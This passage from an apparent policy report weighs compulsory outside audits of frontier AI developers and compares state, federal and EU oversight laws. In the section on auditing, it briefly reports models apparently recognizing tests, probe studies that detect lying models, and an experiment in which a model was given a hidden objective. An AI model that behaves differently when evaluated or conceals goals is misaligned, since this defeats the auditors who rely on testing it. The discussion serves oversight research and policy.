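The terms can also change quickly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. The one-page accord did little to settle the matter because it does not say how the reviews should work.

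A voluntary system also penalizes careful companies, which pay for the checks. Brundage and colleagues point out that a less careful competitor can make the same safety claims at lower cost.

### 3. Outsiders with access can detect what matters

Trade associations have directed much of their criticism at this premise. TechNet's representative told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) wrote that there was no consensus on the standards auditors should follow. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) objected to judging whether a catastrophic risk was "unreasonable" when the bill does not say whether a 0.1% or 0.01% chance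 would be reasonable.

These are fair questions, and researchers who study testing can't answer them yet. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, acknowledge that many tests are poor and that the results of an attack on a model's safeguards depend on the attackers' skill.

Another problem is that models may recognize tests, as newer Claude models seemed to in the British government's replays. Auditors can partly get around this by reading records of a model's ordinary work, although the model may also recognize that those records could be read. They can also examine the model's internal activity, which may be harder for it to disguise.

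Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much such access helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. Then they varied how much of the model each probe could see, how many questions it could ask, and how large the probe was. They did this for three tasks:

- **Fairness.** The probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. The researchers built 1,650 small models for this task. More questions and larger probes helped more than deeper access.
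- **Manipulation.** The probe had to detect whether a developer had secretly replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different question. Here access to the model's internal activity was decisive.
- **Lies.** The probe had to tell whether one of four language models was lying. Seeing a single internal layer gave most of the benefit. When the probes met unfamiliar kinds of lies, deeper access did not always help, but larger probes did.

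The results support the premise in the case that matters most, because auditors seem to need deep access mainly when the company or the model might be deceiving them. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team that could see the weights and training data found the objective, but a team with only an ordinary customer's access did not.

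But these were favorable conditions. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and the probes learned from examples that researchers had already labeled as honest or dishonest. An auditor of a new frontier model would not have a reliable set of its lies for training probes. On the other hand, the probes show only the least auditors could achieve, because better methods might do more with the same access.

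Outsiders can therefore find some serious problems but can't show that none exist. This limit matters less for a compliance audit like the one in Illinois, which mostly checks whether a company kept its promises.

The immaturity of testing also counts against letting companies assess themselves, the alternative the Business Software Alliance preferred. Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania said that even the developers "seem unable to reliably predict or control the systems' behavior," according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). If outsiders can't measure a danger well, the company probably can't either, so its reassurances deserve less trust.

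CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), a letter from another technology trade association, proposed as a compromise that Illinois first study whether qualified auditors and usable standards exist, as Virginia is doing. Virginia's study will look at whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license organizations to apply them.

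A study would be useful, but it doesn't have to come first. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that Illinois had already allowed time by starting the audits in 2028. Like the California committee that backed the deleted audit clause, it expected the requirement itself to create the missing supply of auditors. It also suggested that the state's emergency agency publish guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

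### 4. Findings will change conduct

Some direct evidence supports outside checks. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers fixed them. They also expect companies to invest in safeguards earlier if they know that someone will check. In Gujarat, honest audits led factories to pollute less, though mainly those with the most to fear from the regulator.

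Critics expect compulsory audits to be much less useful than supporters do. NetChoice called the Illinois audit "theater," and CCIA warned of "process for process's sake." Companies might learn to satisfy a checklist while the public becomes less vigilant. The public may also expect too much of an audit. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditing has never closed its "expectations gap": many people think a clean audit means there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less.

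An honest audit can do harm if it misses most flaws but still leads more people to rely on a model. Suppose one in five developers has a serious hidden flaw, and a quick audit catches such a flaw 30% of the time. The chance that a developer with a clean report has a flaw is still about 15%, down from 20%. If the clean report doubles the number of hospitals relying on the developer's model, the expected harm goes up. A thorough audit that catches 90% of flaws would cut the chance to about 2.4%, and the hospitals would then be right to feel safer.

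This is a good argument against shallow audits that draw confident conclusions, but a weaker one against audits in general, because a report can state what the auditor took on trust and what would make the findings out of date. Audits can also work more like penetration testing, in which security experts look for any way to break into a system instead of going through a fixed list, so a company can't prepare just by tidying its records.

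Someone also has to act on a finding. In Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said of a federal bill that without federal staff to enforce the rules, "it's just words on paper." Under the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced in July 2026, a violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company that remained in violation for 30 days after an audit exposed it could owe $30 million. SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation, so a daily penalty would give a company a much stronger reason to fix the problem quickly.

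### 5. The benefits exceed the costs

For the largest companies, auditors' fees are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues estimated the fees at $300,000 to several million dollars, depending on how thorough the audit is. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier training program in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. A $5 million audit would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million program.

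Some estimates of compliance costs are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the European Union's AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. But these estimates cover compliance with a broad law, not audits of frontier developers. OpenAI could also easily afford a €400,000 bill that might ruin a startup.

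Suppose five developers each spend $5 million a year on a thorough audit and another $5 million on staff time, or $50 million in total. Counting only money, the audits would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 20,000. If the worst plausible disaster would do only $1 billion in damage, the audits would have to cut its yearly chance by five percentage points, which is hard to believe. Much of the disagreement about cost probably comes from different views of how bad an AI disaster could be.

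**Delay** could cost far more than the fees. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, explains that companies earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. If a new model brings in $10 billion a year, a three-week wait for outside testers would put about $575 million of sales at risk. The company would make some of those sales later, and testers could start before the company finished its own tests. Delay is still a serious objection to holding up every release, but it hardly applies to a yearly audit of what the company has already done.

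Companies seem to worry most that outside checks will expose their secrets. NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, told the Washington Examiner that the federal bill's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets and private records at risk. Developers fear that evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. According to The Indian Express, the companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from being embedded at two companies at once.

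Companies in other industries face a similar problem when one considers buying another. A "clean team" may study the confidential records and stay out of decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the British institute have also tried a protected computing environment, as Google DeepMind did for its double-blind evaluation, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

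Access to a model's weights would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Even if auditors work only on the company's own computers, each auditor with deep access is another person a spy could bribe. Companies already take a milder risk with every customer. Goyal and colleagues point out that ordinary access is enough to copy some of a model's abilities or extract parts of its training data.

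Trade secrets are harder to protect when they are also evidence of risk. If Alder has found a faster way to train models, its competitors would want to know, but so should anyone judging how soon Alder's models will become dangerous. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, think that concerns about revealing information on AI-driven research are mostly manageable, though they would keep some breakthroughs out of public view. Letting an auditor show the evidence to the government but not to the public seems a reasonable compromise.

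The **entrenchment** objection is that the rules protect large companies from new competitors. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, called the Illinois audit an "expensive requirement" for companies with few lawyers or none, Shaw Local reported. NetChoice argued that uncertain rules would discourage investors. But the Illinois audit, like SB 53's safety plan, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford lawyers.

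*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a pseudonymous commentary from Amuse on X, makes a better version of the objection. It argues that if only three firms can inspect and every appointment takes nine months, the shortage can keep a new company out as effectively as a ban. In response to this concern, the FRONTIER Act would require continuing assessment by a licensed verifier only from companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would also have Congress's investigators study the supply of assessors every year.

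Even so, smaller companies might not escape the burden. Hyperdimensional predicts that a developer without a certificate would struggle to get insurance and to sell to large businesses. Ball sees this as an advantage, because it would reward certification even if the law did not require it. But it would also bring back the entrenchment problem, because a startup would face these difficulties while it waited for an inspector.

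### Objections a better law could answer

Many of these objections apply only to some kinds of outside check. A high revenue threshold protects startups. A yearly audit of past conduct does not delay a release, and checking whether a company kept its promises does not require judging how much risk is reasonable. The state can choose the auditors if companies would otherwise shop for lenient ones.

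But the remedies can conflict. A compliance audit avoids the hardest scientific questions, but this makes its clean reports more likely to mislead people who think the auditor has judged the model safe. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once protects secrets, but it shrinks a small pool of experts and makes it harder for them to compare companies. Brundage and colleagues consider such comparisons one of the main benefits of outside audits.

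Some objections apply to every design for outside checks. Any useful check reveals some secrets to outsiders, no test can prove that a model is harmless, and some people will treat a clean report as a guarantee. Forgoing outside checks would solve only the first problem. A company's own tests can't prove that its model is harmless either, and the public can also trust a company's assurances too much.

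### Liability, government testing and licensing

A state that rejected compulsory audits could try to control the same risks in other ways, which the table compares on the same five points.

| | Compulsory audits | Liability with insurance | Government testing | A licensing agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it counter the incentive to understate risk? | Yes, if the company does not choose the auditor | Partly, because owners and insurers can lose only so much | Yes, unless industry or politics influences the testers | Yes, with the same exception |
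| Does it reach unwilling companies? | Yes | Yes, though often only after harm | Only if the law makes it compulsory | Yes |
| Can it find hidden problems? | Yes, with enough access | Through an insurer's inspections, or later in court | Better at testing models than at checking a company's conduct | Only if the agency has good testers and inspectors |
| Will it change conduct? | Yes, if someone can act on the findings | Through damages and premiums | Yes, if the government can demand changes | Yes, because the company needs approval |
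| What is the main cost? | Fees, staff time and loss of secrecy | Premiums and lawsuits | Public money and scarce experts | Delay and political discretion |

Weil would rather rely on liability with insurance than on private verifiers. An advantage of this approach is that the state does not have to know which safeguards work. But it may not replace audits. Brundage and colleagues, like Freedman and Hadfield, think insurers need outside checks to price the risk. An insurer could refuse to cover an unaudited developer, or charge it more.

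Government testers have no clients to lose and can use secret knowledge about foreign hackers or weapons. The British institute's candid reports on Claude Mythos 5 suggest a public body can do this work well. The American equivalent, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much weaker. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* supports compulsory testing before release but says the center's $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically. Three thorough audits at $5 million each would use up the whole budget.

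Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, doubts that more money would be enough. He argues that private bodies can pay experts more, buy computing power faster and win trust abroad more easily. According to Ball, the administration fired a new head of the center with frontier AI experience within days of hiring him. Ball has a stake in the question, since he was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this and is affiliated with Fathom, which promotes private verifiers. But the firing illustrates a danger of relying on one government office.

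Representative Josh Gottheimer wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models and says outside audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X.

A licensing agency would have the most power, because a company could not release a model without the agency's approval. Drug regulators have this power over medicines, but they can rely on established methods for judging clinical trials. An AI agency would have to make decisions before there was agreement on how to test models.

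The federal government came close to such a system in mid-2026. Ball wrote that a supposedly voluntary testing program had become compulsory approval in practice. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Nobody, apparently including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to win approval. Ball expected the government to refuse every request until it had a standard it trusted.

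The administration later told companies that it would not publish its framework for reviewing models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. He expected it to be far more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration's approach. His criticism seems right, but it applies mainly to secret rules. An agency with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would be less arbitrary, although it might still be slow.

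Some people who distrust licensing for AI models would license the auditors instead. King favors this in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* because licensed verifiers would judge whether each of the largest companies had an adequate plan, so Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law. But if companies needed a verifier's certificate to sell their models or get insurance, the certificate would work much like a license, except that a private body would issue it.

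## State, federal or European oversight

If a law requires outside checks, a government has to decide who may do them and what happens when a company fails one. California's law has become the template for most American proposals, but Congress may take that authority away from the states. The European Commission already has stronger powers over the same companies than any US state.

### How California's text became the template

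New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum, she complained that the bill placed broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

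New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original text and replaced it with something very close to SB 53. New York now uses California's thresholds, definition of a catastrophic risk and ten topics for a safety plan. Legislators also copied California's findings on the benefits of transparency.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
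| Supervising office | Cal OES, the emergency agency | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts, and renew it every two years |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
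| Power to add reporting duties | No general power | Yes, by regulation |

New York's shorter deadline matters less than it seems, because the state also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. If the attack on Hugging Face did not meet California's definition, it presumably would not meet New York's either.

Placing the new office in the Department of Financial Services may matter more. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it knows how to examine reluctant companies, though it has little experience with AI. Large developers will fund the office through fees, which California does not charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The office can share companies' summaries of internal-use risks with other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

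The office may require more information from companies, such as details of what happened after an incident. Legislators dropped audits from the bill, and the law does not list them among these extra duties. A company would probably sue if the office tried to require an audit by regulation. New York also left out SB 53's whistleblower protections. Its fine for failing to register is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a trivial amount for a large developer.

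Illinois also copied SB 53 and added a yearly audit. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill with SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It passed a state House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which did not pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

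### The federal attempts to override state law

Under the U.S. Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called *preemption*, so Congress can displace SB 53 by passing a statute. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."

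By May, several steps had stalled, including the Commerce Department's review to identify onerous state laws, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state AI laws. He seems right about the executive order, because a president can sue a state or withhold some money from it but cannot repeal its laws. None of the administration's main attempts has been a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), so developers still have to obey SB 53.

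However, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, but Colorado's decision and the letter to Utah suggest that a state may back down without losing in court, because it expects a fight with Washington.

### Is there really a patchwork?

The main argument for preemption is that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which opposed the Illinois audit, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate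 depends on the association's own assumptions.

These numbers are weak evidence about frontier safety laws. Three states have enacted detailed ones, and those laws are nearly uniform. A company can write one safety plan for all of them and report every incident within 72 hours. The remaining differences, mainly New York's registration requirement and Illinois's audit requirement, add duties but don't conflict with California's law.

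The laws also allow federal rules to replace state ones. New York's office, for example, may designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own, which companies can then follow instead. But Congress has not passed one. If it preempted the state laws without replacing them, it would remove the differences between states by leaving no standard in any of them.

Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave a better example of a patchwork at a debate on December 1. Some states require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting the information needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a real conflict, but the leading federal bill would not resolve it because it lets states keep their own age-verification rules.

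The argument would be stronger if the states' rules diverged. California may soon set its own safety standards, and New York can add reporting duties by regulation. If the two states required different tests for the same danger, a developer might spend weeks repeating work without making anyone safer. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, also thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. People who agree that Congress should act can still disagree about whether it should stop states from doing more.

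### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined frontier safety with workforce training, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have required large developers to disclose information about their models and get outside audits. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* described these requirements as a trade for a freeze on state laws.

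The freeze would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. It would have covered state laws on how developers build models, but would have left states free to regulate how people use them. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override the state frontier laws, while Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office is probably the better guide to what the sponsors intended.

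The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that the industry would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court. The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills and moved its safety rules into the FRONTIER Act.

### The FRONTIER Act

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from SB 53 but goes further on outside checking. It has two levels:

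- A *large* developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would need a yearly compliance audit.
- A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, which would judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

The compliance auditor would have access to personnel and systems as well as documents, an improvement on Illinois's approach. The verifier would cover internal use of models, report at least every six months, and send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model.

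The bill would also fix the main weakness in SB 53's incident reporting by requiring developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

But the company would still choose and pay its verifier, and people injured in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only if they could prove willful misconduct. The department could revoke the license of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be too dangerous, but that would come too late to prevent the worst disasters.

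The standard verifiers would apply is also weak. A company's safeguards would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company with the precise safety plan, builds a model expected to save 10,000 lives through medical research. The model also has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 500,000 people, which is 5,000 expected deaths. It could pass even if a cheap filter would remove most of the danger. A better standard would also require the company to take reasonable precautions.

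The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. Unlike the June draft, it sets no time limit. It is unclear what "new" means. According to an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill would override new state laws in these areas. A court might find that SB 53 is not new. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of the laws the clause targets.

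If the sponsors' reading is right, companies might spend months under neither a state nor a federal duty to follow a safety plan. The ban on state obligations has no delayed start, while large developers would have up to a year to publish federal safety plans and hire compliance auditors. The verifiers' assessments could begin even later.

States would keep some powers. They could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably continue its unfair-competition and nuisance case against OpenAI. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and could sue over violations of the federal law. California's registry of auditors might also survive, because it regulates auditors and not developers.

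The bill contains no whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical commentary, objects that an employee could report a danger through the new federal channel and then lose their job. Employees in California might still have some protection, because SB 53's rules against retaliation do not seem to fall within the three areas where the bill would displace state law.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

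OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) calls for "reverse federalism," in which Congress adopts rules that states have tried. OpenAI wants yearly independent audits of large developers and periodic technical assessments by federally certified organizations. It also wants the federal testing center to evaluate the most capable models before release, and Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks.

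The center could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the company could release the model without penalty. One argument for this rule is that a slow agency should not be able to delay every model indefinitely, but the rule would make safety depend on the center's budget. The company would also have less reason to help the center finish on time, since it could release the model either way.

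The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the plan's most important requirements, including the audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. This claim seems too strong for compliance audits, but fair for the severe-risk evaluations.

OpenAI's plan for incident reports, which predates the Hugging Face attack, covers only "deployed models." One of the models in that attack was still unreleased.

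Anthropic has also preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said AI development would continue whether or not the federal government had acted. That year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because Congress had no federal plan to replace them. He later called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, which goes further than OpenAI's plan.

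| Proposal | Outside checking | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Audits of large developers | Frozen for three years, unless renewed |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly compliance audits; continuing assessment of the largest developers | No "new substantive obligations" in three areas, with no time limit |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yearly audits, periodic assessments and federal tests without power to block a release | Preempted |
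| Anthropic's position | Independent evaluators who publish their own conclusions; government power to block a release | Opposed a freeze that had no federal standard behind it |

### After the November elections

None of these proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on July 23 and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought parts of the package might get a vote in December. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January must be reintroduced.

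The balance of power will have changed by then, as Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. On November 19 she released a summary of a version with "floor preemption," which would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also add audits of AI systems that help to build new models, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Trahan has not released the full text.

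Representative Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a bill on testing and auditing that would also set minimum federal standards. He told Bloomberg Government he would reject a federal ceiling on state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A federal law ending the states' role therefore looks less likely than it did in the summer, and so does a quick agreement. President Trump can veto a bill, and Democrats would be 31 votes short of overriding him in the House and 11 short in the Senate. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive.

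### The federal testing center

The center that OpenAI wants to strengthen has been getting weaker. Until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and remains part of the Commerce Department.

In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put the center's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget and less than the $15 million Third Way had reported. The center's last permanent director resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is filling in.

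It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information.

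Supporters of the move argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. A White House official also blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. But critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, and without published reports, outsiders could not tell whether it had.

The FRONTIER Act would not solve this. The secretary of commerce, a political appointee, would choose the official who licenses the verifiers. The secretary could also issue emergency orders without that official's agreement. Courts could review a final order, but the bill gives outsiders no clear way to challenge a secretary who ignored a verifier's warning. Public reports and the right of state attorneys general to sue would help, but neither could force the secretary to act.

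### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for the developer. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

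Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Like SB 53, that chapter requires a company to write and follow a safety framework, but its substantive requirements go further. The company must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also define how much risk it will accept and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

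The code requires a company to use outside evaluators unless its model is at least as safe as an earlier one, or it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the company must account for the added uncertainty.

Suppose Birch, the imaginary company with the vague plan, signs the code and builds a model much better at hacking than its last one. Under SB 53, Birch could test the model with its own staff and truthfully report that no outsider took part. The code would require it to look for outside evaluators, but Birch would still choose them, and the exception for a failed search could become a loophole if qualified evaluators remain scarce.

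The outside checks required in Europe are mainly evaluations of models. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit of whether a company has followed its framework, but the European code does not. An outside tester in Europe might therefore find that Birch's filters are weak, while an auditor in Illinois might find that Birch never ran a test it had promised.

**Enforcement** is where Europe differs most from the states. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission can now:

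- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code;
- require a company to reduce a serious risk;
- restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market;
- fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. A company that regarded California's fine as a minor expense would have to take a fine of that size seriously.

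These powers are new, so it is too early to know how well the Commission will use them. It can order its own evaluation when a company's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate systemic risks, but it has no permanent inspectors inside the companies. Its authority also depends mostly on whether a company offers a model in Europe. If Alder used a dangerous model only in its own offices in San Francisco, the Commission would have much more trouble intervening than California would.

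### What each level is best placed to do

**Expertise.** The federal government should be best at judging the most dangerous AI abilities because it has access to secret intelligence. A state auditor can find out whether Alder tested for biological weapons, but a federal expert may be better able to tell whether the test measured the right thing. The federal advantage is mostly potential for now, since the testing center has little money and no permanent leader. The European Commission can hire its own experts but cannot count on access to American intelligence. The states have the least technical expertise, though New York's financial supervisors have some experience examining companies.

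Congress can set rules for the whole country, including for a company that left California to avoid the state's law. But California is home to most of the leading developers and can regulate their internal activities. It can also regulate a company based elsewhere that does business in the state. The risks cross state and national borders, since the same AI agent can break into a company in New York and a government portal in Australia.

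States have so far legislated faster than the European Union or Congress. California enacted SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed its predecessor, and New York and Illinois soon followed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until five years later. Congress has debated for years without passing a comparable law. In an emergency, however, the federal government might be faster. A president or cabinet secretary with clear legal authority could act within hours, without having to persuade individual states to cooperate.

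Political pressure affects state, federal and European oversight. California's legislators dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 after the industry objected, and Utah's bill died after the White House intervened. Federal oversight concentrates the pressure on a single body, and a new president, or a sitting one who changes position, can stop its work. The European Commission is less exposed to American lobbying, but it has to consider trade with the United States and pressure from European companies that want lighter rules.

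The best argument for letting more than one government keep some power is that one may act when another does not. While the federal testing center published nothing, California's attorney general demanded records from OpenAI and took it to court. That might not have happened if a federal law had made the federal government the only enforcer. The overlap also has drawbacks, including repeated paperwork and more people handling dangerous secrets. Governments could also give conflicting orders, for instance if California shut down a model that the Pentagon was using. Congress could reduce that danger by giving federal officials final authority over emergency shutdowns while leaving states the power to require audits and investigate.

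A federal floor fits this division better than a ceiling, but it needs careful wording. Suppose the federal law required reports of any loss of control within 72 hours, and a state required them within 24 hours but only when someone was hurt. The state law would set a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents. If courts had to decide which law was "more protective" as a whole, companies could spend years arguing over the answer. Congress could avoid most of that by applying the test to each duty separately. A company would then have to report every loss of control within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone was hurt.
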